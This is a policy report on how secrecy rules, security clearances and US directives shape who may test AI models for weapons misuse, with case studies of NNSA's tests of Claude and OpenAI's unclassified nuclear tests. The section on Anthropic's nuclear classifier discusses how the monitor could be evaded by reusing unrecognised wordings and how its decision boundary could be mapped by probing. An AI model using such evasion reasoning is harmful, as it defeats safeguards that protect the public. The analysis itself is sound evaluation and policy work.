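# Security Clearances and Classified Threat Information as Limits on Outsourcing AI Evaluations

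## Classification, security clearances and the parts of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or will do. Developers evaluate their own models before release, and government institutes and a small number of independent organisations run further tests. Some evaluations measure how much a model could help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or break into a computer network.

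Governments classify part of the knowledge behind such tests, including weapon designs and much of what their intelligence services learn about who is seeking a weapon, how, and where the effort has stalled. To see this material, a person needs a security clearance, which is an official decision that they may receive classified information up to a stated level.

Classified threat information is a problem for outside evaluators, meaning organisations that test a model and are neither its developer nor a government body, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. They are valuable because they are independent of the developer, but if they lack clearances, the law may bar them from learning what the test should look for.

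### Who may see classified information

In the United States, the general rules for classification come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which federal energy regulations still cited in August 2026. It sets three levels by the harm a leak could do: Confidential for "damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The information must also concern a subject listed in the order, such as intelligence sources and methods, weaknesses in infrastructure, or weapons of mass destruction.

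A person can get access to classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (the clearance proper), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. The need to know is the strictest condition for an evaluator. The order defines it as a determination within the executive branch that someone requires specific information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function", so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. An evaluator whom a developer pays to test a chatbot performs no governmental function until an agency decides otherwise. Agencies must also establish the need before they begin clearance procedures, so an evaluator cannot get a clearance in advance in the hope of work.

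Even if its staff hold security clearances, an organisation needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, before it may do classified work. People may read and discuss the most sensitive intelligence only inside a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built to prevent eavesdropping, where phones are not allowed. Any computer system that stores or processes classified information must keep unauthorised people out, so a tester cannot type a classified question into a model on a company's ordinary servers. Someone must first install a copy of the model on an approved system.

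The British system is broadly similar, though its levels do not match the American ones exactly. "Official" covers routine government business and is much broader than the American "Confidential".

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Confidential, Secret, Top Secret | Official, Secret, Top Secret |
| Clearance for a person | Confidential, Secret or Top Secret; L or Q at the Energy Department | Security Check (SC) for Secret; Developed Vetting (DV) for Top Secret |
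| Approval for an organisation | Facility clearance | Facility Security Clearance, formerly "List X" |
| Main criminal laws on disclosure | Espionage Act of 1917; Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Official Secrets Act 1989; National Security Act 2023 |

### Restricted Data and the people it binds

The sanctions in the executive order apply to government employees and to contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. They do not apply to a private laboratory that works from library books and has no tie to the government. The Espionage Act applies more widely, to anyone who holds national defence information without authority and deliberately passes it on. In *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, quotes the jury instructions from an espionage trial in which an appeals court upheld the conviction.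 Under those instructions, information that the government has made public, and that anyone can lawfully find, does not relate to the national defence.

Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate and stricter category, Restricted Data, which Congress created in 1946 and kept, with revisions, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the material that can fuel a bomb), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or moved out of the category. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A—Introduction*, the rules apply to anyone, including companies and private institutions, who has access to such data or generates information that might qualify. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until the Energy Department's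 classification director decides its status, which is why nuclear secrets are often called "born secret".

The Department of Energy can classify work that a private party did without a government contract. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart C—Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to do this, and they must act in writing and notify the public. The same rules presume that basic physics, chemistry and engineering are unclassified, and that detailed designs and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives are classified.

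An uncleared evaluator who asks a model a probing question about weapon design may get a detailed reply that might contain Restricted Data. *Subpart D—Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires anyone who wants to publish such material to have the Energy Department review it first. This applies even to material drawn only from published sources, because the open literature may contain information that is still classified. Until the review, the holder must protect the material at the highest classification level that might apply. Read literally, this means that an uncleared tester could produce a document that he or she has no authorised way to store. Most of this text dates from 2018, before today's chatbots existed, and it is uncertain how the department would apply it to a private evaluator.

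### The six parts of an evaluation

An evaluation has six parts: the model, the questions, the answer key, the threat model, the pass mark and the results. Each can be secret or open independently of the others.

The model is usually a commercial product, which the developer may guard closely but which is not classified. That could change if the Pentagon goes ahead with a plan, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, to let companies train models on classified military data in accredited data centres, which company staff would need clearances to enter. An outside evaluator without clearances could not test such a model at all, even with harmless questions.

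The questions are the prompts or tasks, and the answer key is the rule for marking the replies. An unclassified question can have a classified answer key, as the example below shows, though people tend to assume otherwise.

The threat model describes who would do what with the AI model's help. Every misuse test has one, even if nobody wrote it down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes this point about the three main methods: automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and trials that compare people with and without a model. One such trial, from March 2026, gave biosecurity knowledge tasks to novices with several leading models and to novices with ordinary internet search, so the threat actor in its design is a beginner.

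*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explicitly limits whom its test covers. It leaves out people with no technical training, because they could not act on the guidance, and people with medium or high skill, because they could plan an attack without a model and counting them would inflate the measured effect. This is a sensible default for someone working from public knowledge, but it rests on assumptions about attackers that could be wrong. If an intelligence service knew of a group with a capable scientist who was stuck at one step, the test would have excluded the person who mattered, and its designers would have no way to find out.

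The pass mark is the score at which a result counts as dangerous. For hacking, the US government has made this part of the evaluation classified. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, decides which models cross the threshold.

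Results can stay secret even when the public knows the test took place. Anthropic did not disclose what government testers found when they questioned its Claude models about nuclear weapons, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

Keeping any part of an evaluation secret makes that part harder to check. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends that an evaluation's design, scoring and difficulty be clear, and ideally open for others to inspect, compare and improve. Classifying the answer key prevents nearly everyone who might have spotted a mistake in it from seeing it.

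### A worked example with cake

Suppose a small country guards the recipe for a ceremonial cake, and bakers in a rival country are trying to copy it. The small country's government wants to know whether a chatbot would help the bakers. An evaluator asks the model why a sponge cake sinks in the middle. Any cookbook has the answer. An unclassified answer key might list five causes, among them too much baking powder and an oven door opened too soon, and give 20 points for each.

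Suppose the government has an informant in the rival kitchen, who reports that the bakers have dealt with four of the causes and keep failing because they open the oven door. The government's own key gives all 100 points for the oven door and none for the rest. A model that explains only the other four causes scores 80 on the open key and 0 on the secret one, while a model that mentions only the door scores 20 and 100. The question and the cookbook facts are the same for both keys. The secret is which fact matters, and a rival who saw the key would learn how to fix the cake and might also guess that there was an informant.

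The pass mark can be secret even when the answer key is public. Suppose the informant adds that the rival bakers have enough flour for ten more attempts but will need about fifteen. Help that saves them two attempts would not be enough, but help that saves five would let them make the cake. Publishing five as the pass mark would reveal how short of flour the bakers are, even though the number looks harmless.

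Scores can also reveal classified information. An evaluator who never saw the secret scoring key could work it out by comparing two models' transcripts after learning that one model scored 0 and the other 100. A government that lets outsiders ask the questions but has cleared officials score the answers may therefore still have to withhold the scores.

### Public facts that become classified when gathered

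Everything in the government's key in the example could also be found in a cookbook. American rules allow such material to be classified through what they call classification by compilation. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that no item reveals alone and that meets the ordinary standards for classification. The rules on Restricted Data similarly cover large numbers of items whose "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value to justify classification.

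Officials can separate the secret passages of an ordinary document from the rest, and both sets of rules encourage them to put secrets in a classified addendum so that the body can circulate. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, did something similar when it kept some information classified but wrote a list of nuclear warning signs at a level that it could share with Anthropic. A compilation is hard to divide this way because no single line is the secret one. For that reason, classifiers never mark individual passages in Restricted Data that is secret by compilation.

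Specialists disagree about whether the doctrine makes sense. Quist thinks that gathering information should never make it secret, because an adversary can gather the same items. On this view, if releasing one unclassified fact does no damage, releasing a thousand such facts does none either, and if the assembled pieces do reveal a secret, someone should have classified one of the pieces. The opposing view is that the whole can reveal what no single piece does, so releasing a compilation can do more damage than the sum of its parts. The later book-chapter version of *Classification of Compilations of Information* includes a puzzle that the doctrine's defenders have trouble with. Suppose the location of one American missile silo is unclassified and the list of all 500 is classified. Two careful officials could disagree about whether a list of 23, or of 498, is classified.

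This dispute matters less for AI testing than it might seem, because both sides would let a government classify a list that its own experts had ranked. Quist's rule covers only compilations to which the compiler has added nothing of substance, such as an alphabetical directory. He treats a list differently if an expert used judgment to choose what went on it, and he cites guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the completeness of a list, or its standing as an "official evaluation", may itself be classified. A good bank of test questions nearly always depends on expert judgment, since a specialist goes through thousands of published facts, picks the few dozen that would matter to a weapon-maker, and weights them.

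If a chemist with no government ties ranks the same published papers for a private evaluator, the executive order does not cover the list, because the government neither owns nor controls it. An outside evaluator may therefore lawfully write something that a government scientist would have to handle as classified. This freedom is doubtful in the nuclear field. In 1979 a federal court barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the question.

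Language models might accidentally reveal classified information by combining unclassified data, and officials noticed this risk early. At a Pentagon symposium in February 2024, an audience member asked Xavier Lugo, who led the department's task force on generative AI, how it was dealing with the problem. Lugo remarked that the question was a popular one (DefenseScoop, 2024). In an evaluation, this could happen within a single reply, and an uncleared marker would have no way to recognise it.

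### Access to the model and access to the threat

Most writing on "access" for evaluators is about access to the model, which the developer can grant. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into access to the model itself, information about the model, and time. It proposes three levels, ranging from only sending queries and reading the replies to examining the model's internal workings and full documentation. Evaluators often get little of any of this. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

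Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) build on those levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They list threat models among the material a developer might share at the deepest level, but these are the developer's own and are limited by what the developer knows.

The state controls access to classified threat information, and access to a model can't replace it. An evaluator with all of a model's weights can find out what the model is able to explain, but not which of those explanations a real group lacks. A cleared analyst without access to the model may know what the group lacks, but can't test whether the model would supply it. Developers refuse access because they worry about stolen intellectual property, which contracts or secure interfaces can help protect, while a government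 worries about exposing a source and keeps wide discretion to refuse. Under the U.S. Code (2014), an agency that denies or ends someone's access must normally give that person reasons and a chance to respond, but the agency head can withhold both where national security requires it.

The June 2026 order covers access to both models and classified threat information. Developers may choose to give the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Agencies are to share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". An outside evaluator who wanted both the model and the threat information would need the developer and the agency to agree, and the order requires neither to do so.

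## How the US government divided AI testing into unclassified and classified work

The Biden administration tried to bring AI models and classified threat information together inside the government. Section 3.3 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25, assigned unclassified tests to a unit of the Commerce Department and classified tests to agencies that already held the relevant secrets. The Trump administration rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, but the Commerce unit still exists under another name.

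### Who was to test what

Commerce was to work through its AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute would be the developers' main point of contact in government and would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before release. These tests would cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, "system autonomy" (roughly, a model's ability to act without human direction) and, where appropriate, risks to privacy and civil rights. The memorandum assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department rather than the institute.

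The dates in the table count from October 24, 2024, when President Biden issued the memorandum.

| Field | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | Deadlines for the classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Commerce | National Security Agency (NSA) | Able to test within 120 days (February 21, 2025) |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department, mainly the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | The same | Able to test within 120 days (February 21, 2025); first evaluations within 180 days (April 22, 2025) |
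| Chemical and biological weapons | Commerce | No agency yet; Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce to write a roadmap | Roadmap within 210 days (May 22, 2025); pilot project at Energy within 270 days (July 21, 2025) |
| Autonomous behaviour | Commerce | None named | None |

Commerce had 180 days to test at least two frontier models, if companies cooperated, and to issue guidance to developers on how to test for these risks. Its first annual report to the President was due within 270 days. All these dates fell after Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025, so his administration inherited most of the work.

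NSM-25 divided tests of hacking ability by classification. Commerce could run any test based on public knowledge, and the NSA would use classified material to test how far a misused model could speed up an attack. Commerce could not lead any nuclear test, even one made of textbook physics questions, because that work was divided by subject. NSM-25 does not explain this choice, but a likely reason is that even harmless questions can produce Restricted Data, which the Energy Department is responsible for under the Atomic Energy Act.

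The instructions to the Energy Department are the most detailed in section 3.3. NNSA was to build and maintain facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, "including using restricted data and relevant classified threat information". It needed automated tests it could update regularly and an interface for experts to question a model by hand. It also needed technical and legal arrangements for moving models into these facilities quickly, whether the models belonged to the government, came from a company, or had weights anyone could download.

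NNSA was to test each model largely as it arrived and, where appropriate, again after fine-tuning (further training on selected material) to see whether changes could improve its performance. Testing after fine-tuning matters most for downloadable models, because an attacker could retrain one in the same way.

Each initial nuclear evaluation had to finish within 30 days of the model reaching NNSA "at an appropriate classification level". The 30 days therefore began only when the model was ready for use at that level, and excluded any weeks spent on contracts and installation. The drafters also seem to have expected difficulty with the nuclear tests, since they wrote that the NSA "shall develop" its tests but that the Energy Department "shall seek to develop" its own.

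Section 3.3 assigned every classified test to a government agency and none to outside evaluators, though it stated a general policy of deeper partnerships with industry, universities and civil society. The memorandum directed only the government, so organisations such as METR could keep running unclassified tests by agreement with developers.

### The duty to share results

Every agency that ran or funded AI safety tests had to share the results with the Commerce institute within 30 days of finishing them, but only as far as the rules on classified information allowed. This limit kept the institute from seeing all the government's test results, because its uncleared staff could not read the most important findings.

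The time limits were long compared with the pace of model releases. If NNSA took its full 30 days to test a model and another 30 to report, Commerce might not learn of a nuclear risk until 60 days after the model arrived. Agencies could report sooner, but NSM-25 did not require results before a model's release.

The institute would also be the main channel for telling a developer that any agency had found its model dangerous, but classification would limit what it could explain. In the cake example, officials could tell the chatbot's maker that the model had failed, but not that the failure was mentioning the oven door. The developer would have to make the model more cautious about cakes in general, or find someone on its staff who was allowed to hear the explanation.

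Section 3.3 names the President, other agencies and the developers as recipients of the institute's findings, but not outside evaluators. An evaluator who tested a model with public questions would therefore have no right to learn that a classified test of the same model had reached the opposite result.

### How CAISI connects the two sides

Four weeks after Biden issued the memorandum, the institute formed a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests and assess risks together, and to hold red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour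 out of a model. The institute chairs the taskforce, so Commerce took part in discussions of nuclear security, the one field where it could not lead the tests.

A group like this can improve an unclassified test without sharing secret documents. For example, an Energy Department physicist who knows where real weapons programmes stall could advise Commerce to score a public test differently, although the advice might itself be classified.

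In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). TRAINS continued after the change and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

That month CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The three developers agreed to let the government evaluate their models before release and to take part in further assessment and research afterwards. CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the new administration's priorities. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses every dangerous question. Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests.

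The agreements also "support testing in classified environments". An agency can clear its own staff and build secure computers, but because the system is voluntary, it still needs the developer's permission to put an unreleased commercial model on them. An agreement with CAISI can provide that permission in advance, so that the NSA or NNSA does not have to negotiate with each company from the beginning.

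By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This shows that developers regularly give the centre access, but NIST does not say how many of the evaluations used classified facilities or information.

CAISI does this work with little money and unstable leadership. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the government allocates it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. By November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had stopped publishing its reports.

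In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### What the 2026 memorandum kept and dropped

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" President Biden's NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls the Biden memorandum outdated and says it "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

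NSPM-11 required the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing national security AI "at appropriate classification levels" within 120 days, by October 3, 2026. It gave other officials 90 days to write a roadmap for computing resources, including a test range for national security uses if Congress funded it. NSPM-11's testing provisions mainly concern whether AI works reliably for the soldiers and analysts who use it, whereas Section 3.3 of NSM-25 concerned what a commercial model could do for an attacker.

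NSPM-11 also directs agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff and sharing threat intelligence. These partnerships may not help an uncleared evaluator, because their stated purpose is to protect American AI technology, for example from rivals who copy a model by training on its answers. They are also for private-sector companies, so a non-profit evaluator such as METR may not qualify. Under a separate plan, agencies could call on a reserve of experts from outside government.

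Most of section 3.3 has no counterpart in NSPM-11. Trump did not address the memorandum to the Commerce Secretary, and its public text does not assign any agency to test models for nuclear, chemical or biological misuse. The text also does not require results to be sent to Commerce within 30 days or an annual report to the President on dangerous capabilities.

Two of the old tasks have successors elsewhere. Lutnick has designated CAISI as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, which preserves much of its former role. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, provides for a classified benchmark, a successor to the NSA's hacking tests.

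The status of the nuclear tests is less clear. The rescission does not forbid them, since NSPM-11 leaves each department's legal authority intact. NNSA's deadlines for building its tests had passed more than a year earlier, so any facilities it built can stay in use. But the rescission ended NSM-25's instruction to keep testing and report every year, so outsiders no longer have that public schedule for judging the department. NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex, which might assign nuclear tests without the public knowing.

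Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that he did not see NSPM-11 as "a dramatic break" and praised its emphasis on testing. His description fits how NSPM-11 and its predecessor, NSM-25, treat the military's own use of AI. The two memorandums differ more on tests of misuse, because NSM-25 named a responsible agency in most fields and the public text of NSPM-11 does not.

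### Do published criteria support the division?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) examined who carries out inspections in nine other areas, including aircraft, medical software, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It scored each area on how uncertain the risks were, how much harm third parties could suffer, how costly it was to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information was. Public bodies tended to do more of the inspecting themselves where these scores were high.

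They derived a three-step procedure from these cases. A regulator first asks whether an audit is critical by those four measures. It then asks who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access to do the work. Finally, it uses both answers to choose auditors with suitable strengths. Independence matters most in a critical audit, so a public body should conduct it or appoint the auditor. Efficiency matters more in less critical audits, so private auditors can conduct them.

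Stein and colleagues recommend direct public involvement in AI tests that concern a critical risk, use sensitive information and need more access than sending questions and reading replies. They would leave many simpler tests to private evaluators under public oversight. The nuclear tests in NSM-25 fit the criteria for direct public involvement well, especially those that involved fine-tuning. The NSA's tests meet at least the criteria on risk and sensitive information.

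This supports a strong public role that extends beyond government employees. The paper treats outsiders appointed by a public body as equally suitable for critical audits, though their access may depend on a security clearance. It also distinguishes between developing a test, collecting the evidence and judging it. For nuclear plant cybersecurity, private parties help develop the audit, while public bodies judge the results. By this precedent, outside evaluators could help write a nuclear test even if only cleared officials may see its scoring.

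The argument is also circular in one respect. Stein and colleagues measure the sensitivity of information partly by how governments classify it. Classifying a test therefore makes it score as sensitive, and that score then counts in favour of keeping the test with the agency. The procedure can show who should handle information that is properly secret, but not whether the agency was right to make it secret. Stein and colleagues also state that they describe existing practice and did not measure which arrangements work best.

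The paper expects public bodies to be independent partly because the public can scrutinise them, but classification removes most of that scrutiny. ABC News reported in November 2026 that officials had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. It also reported that critics feared the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President might bring the centre more influence and money. If the critics are right, a reserved test would be independent of the developer but still open to political influence, and few people could tell.

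In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) accept that some tests need classified data. They write that some people in private industry can get clearances, but that developing tests on a large scale with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible with the most sensitive material. They also warn against overestimating the need for clearances. Much of the work on biological tests requires none, because a test can measure how well a model explains laboratory methods or helps a user find out why an experiment failed.

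They apply their criteria to three examples:

- Government bodies should develop tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work could require classified information and needs deep access to the model.
- Governments should fund outside organisations to develop trials of whether unclassified information from a model helps people towards a biological weapon.
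- They should do the same for hacking tests that rely only on questions and replies, since much of the necessary knowledge is public and there are experts both inside and outside government.

The examples divide each subject by what each test needs. NSM-25 similarly split hacking tests between Commerce and the NSA, but it kept both kinds inside the government. The examples do not support reserving a whole subject, as the memorandum did with nuclear weapons. The justification for that choice is the unusually broad scope of the Atomic Energy Act. If there were no risk of generating Restricted Data, the criteria would allow outsiders to run a test of nuclear knowledge built from textbooks.

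Employees of Apollo Research and SecureBio helped write the paper, and both organizations could gain from public funding for outside tests. Its recommendations therefore call for some caution, but the claim about laboratory methods is easy to check. Such tests already exist, and novices have taken part in them without clearances.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside testing may be particularly helpful in "highly specialized or classified areas", where developers may not have the necessary data or expertise. But uncleared evaluators lack the same data, so this is an argument for using either a government agency or a private organisation with cleared staff. The Forum also says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. A clearance requirement would reduce that number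 further.

Together, the criteria justify restricting a test to cleared people when its questions, scoring or threat model contain real secrets. They do not justify restricting it to government employees, and they give little reason to restrict tests built from public knowledge.

They also assume the government has enough people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of public staff for AI audits if the risks stay high and a few companies dominate the industry. They expect some tests to need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 80 people at $122,000 each, the salary the paper gives for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst, with nothing left for computers or offices. The NSA and the Energy Department have their own staff, so the government's total capacity is larger.

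The paper suggests a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies to handle sudden increases in work. The pool could start quickly on unclassified tests but would be slower on classified ones, because agencies cannot clear experts for work that has not yet arrived.

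## Nuclear weapons: the US nuclear agency's tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's commercial AI model Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, six months before President Biden directed it to in a memorandum. NNSA's specialists tried to find out whether someone could use the model to help develop a nuclear weapon. Most public information about this work comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting it well.

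### Testing in a Top Secret environment

Because classified questions must stay on approved systems, Anthropic had to bring the model to NNSA. It prepared Claude for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic told Axios that it believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

A pilot programme ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had launched in June 2024. NNSA was still testing that model in November 2024, so the full findings came too late to affect its release, though they could improve the safeguards on later models. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that NNSA was still evaluating its models, without saying which ones.

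Anthropic learned something from the tests, because it told Axios that it planned to share findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. It has publicly confirmed receiving a list of warning signs, some example prompts and NNSA's comments on labelled test cases. It has not said whether it saw scores or which of Claude's answers worried the testers. A cleared employee might have heard more but could not have shared it with uncleared engineers.

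The public knows even less. NNSA and Anthropic have disclosed only one of the six parts of an evaluation, the model tested. An outsider cannot tell whether Claude did well or badly, or whether the second model was more dangerous than the first.

### How NNSA and Anthropic built the classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a nuclear classifier with NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The classifier is an AI system that reads conversations with Claude and labels them as concerning or benign. It does not measure what Claude knows about nuclear weapons.

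The partners built it in five steps:

1. NNSA staff questioned Claude in a secure environment for about a year. They then drew up a list of indicators that separate possible weapons work from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from NNSA's example prompts, Anthropic generated several hundred synthetic ones, some concerning and some harmless, each with the label it expected the classifier to give. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number as more than 300.
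4. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier using NNSA's comments, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

In preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Anthropic published these percentages without the counts behind them, but they reveal the make-up of the test. Every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, so the 3.8% of all prompts that the classifier got wrong are the same prompts as the 5.2% of harmful ones that it missed. Harmful prompts must therefore have made up about 73% of the set (3.8 divided by 5.2). A set of 316 prompts would fit all three percentages:

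| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| All prompts | 219 | 97 | 316 |

In this example, the classifier catches 219 of 231 harmful prompts (94.8%) and gets 304 of 316 labels right (96.2%). These counts are only an illustration, because other totals would also fit.

There were 12 misses (5.2%) and no false alarms, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported the 5.2% as benign conversations mislabelled as harmful. Axios later corrected the story.

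The lack of false alarms in the test doesn't establish that the classifier's false alarm rate is negligible. If the test had 85 benign prompts, a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would still have about an 18% chance of making no mistakes on them. Even a 2% rate matters a great deal in real use, because almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is harmless. If 20 out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were harmful, a classifier with that rate would flag about 2,000 harmless conversations along with 19 harmful ones.

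Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic as an experiment. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, gave Anthropic enough context to see that these were harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were deliberately sending concerning prompts and did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no counts from live use.

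The classifier's misses matter more if they are not random. If it missed harmful conversations at random, someone who held two would escape notice in both only about 0.3% of the time. But someone who finds a wording the classifier does not recognise can reuse it, and may then be no more likely to be caught after a hundred conversations than after one.

### How both sides kept their secrets

NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used synthetic prompts. These allowed NNSA to judge the classifier without reading real users' conversations, and Anthropic to build it without knowing why NNSA considered a subject dangerous.

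The method works because a list of warning signs can be broader than the secret behind it. In the cake example, officials could give the chatbot's maker a list of all five reasons why a sponge sinks. The classifier would then flag questions about both the oven door and baking powder, some of them unnecessarily, but the list would not reveal that the rival bakers were stuck on the door. A test of what the chatbot can contribute cannot hide the secret in this way, because it has to award points for help with the oven door. This difference is why NNSA could help Anthropic build a monitor without sharing its own evaluation.

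Some information still leaks, because whenever NNSA disagreed with one of Anthropic's labels, Anthropic learned something about where the agency draws the line between harmless and dangerous. A company that sent thousands of carefully varied prompts could map much of that line. NNSA can limit this by choosing which prompts to comment on, but neither side has described how it handled the problem.

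The published figures also cannot show what the list leaves out. If NNSA omitted an indicator because it would reveal too much, Anthropic would not have built it into the classifier and would probably not have written test prompts about it either. The classifier could then score 94.8% while missing an entire subject. NNSA's staff might notice the gap but could not always explain it.

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Outside evaluators may benefit less, because the list may be classified even though Anthropic wrote that its own team could receive it. An evaluator without clearances could still test the finished classifier with prompts written from public knowledge, if Anthropic let it see which ones were flagged. This would be a useful check for false alarms, since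 it requires only ordinary questions about reactors, radiotherapy and arms control.

### What OpenAI could test without secrets

OpenAI has tested its models' nuclear knowledge using only unclassified information. The system card, or safety report, released with its o3-mini model describes three such tests (OpenAI, 2025).

For the first, the data company Scale AI recruited and screened ten nuclear and radiological experts, trained them on OpenAI's definitions of risk, and gave them a 20-question quiz. The experts then questioned a version of o3-mini that had no safety training and so would not refuse. They rated 61 of their 123 conversations as Low risk, 54 as Medium, and 8 as High. Several further expert reviews lowered all eight High ratings. When OpenAI gave the prompts from those eight conversations to the version it planned to release, the replies were all Low risk and mostly refusals.

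Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the other two tests, both sets of multiple-choice questions. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, and the other had 87 harder questions that required expert knowledge, practical experience and calculations. According to OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, neither set can be found online, so a model could not have looked up the answers. Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, got 74% on the harder set.

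OpenAI states in both system cards that it used no classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess "certain steps in the weapons development process". It does not name the steps. It concluded that, as far as it could tell from unclassified information, neither model could meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It also wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department.

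In each of the eight disputed conversations, a specialist thought the model had given seriously dangerous help, and later reviewers disagreed. The reviewers may well have been right, but if a dispute depended on whether the model had described a classified design step correctly, they had no authorised way to check.

Unclassified tests are more useful for some nuclear threats than for others. Most of the topics in Hecla's harder set concern radioactive material rather than nuclear explosives: how a "dirty bomb" might spread it, how someone might steal it from a hospital or factory, and how an attacker might sabotage a reactor. Only two of the listed topics, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, are central to what the Atomic Energy Act makes secret. An uncleared specialist can therefore write a reasonable test for much of the subject, although Biden's memorandum assigned the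 whole subject to the Energy Department.

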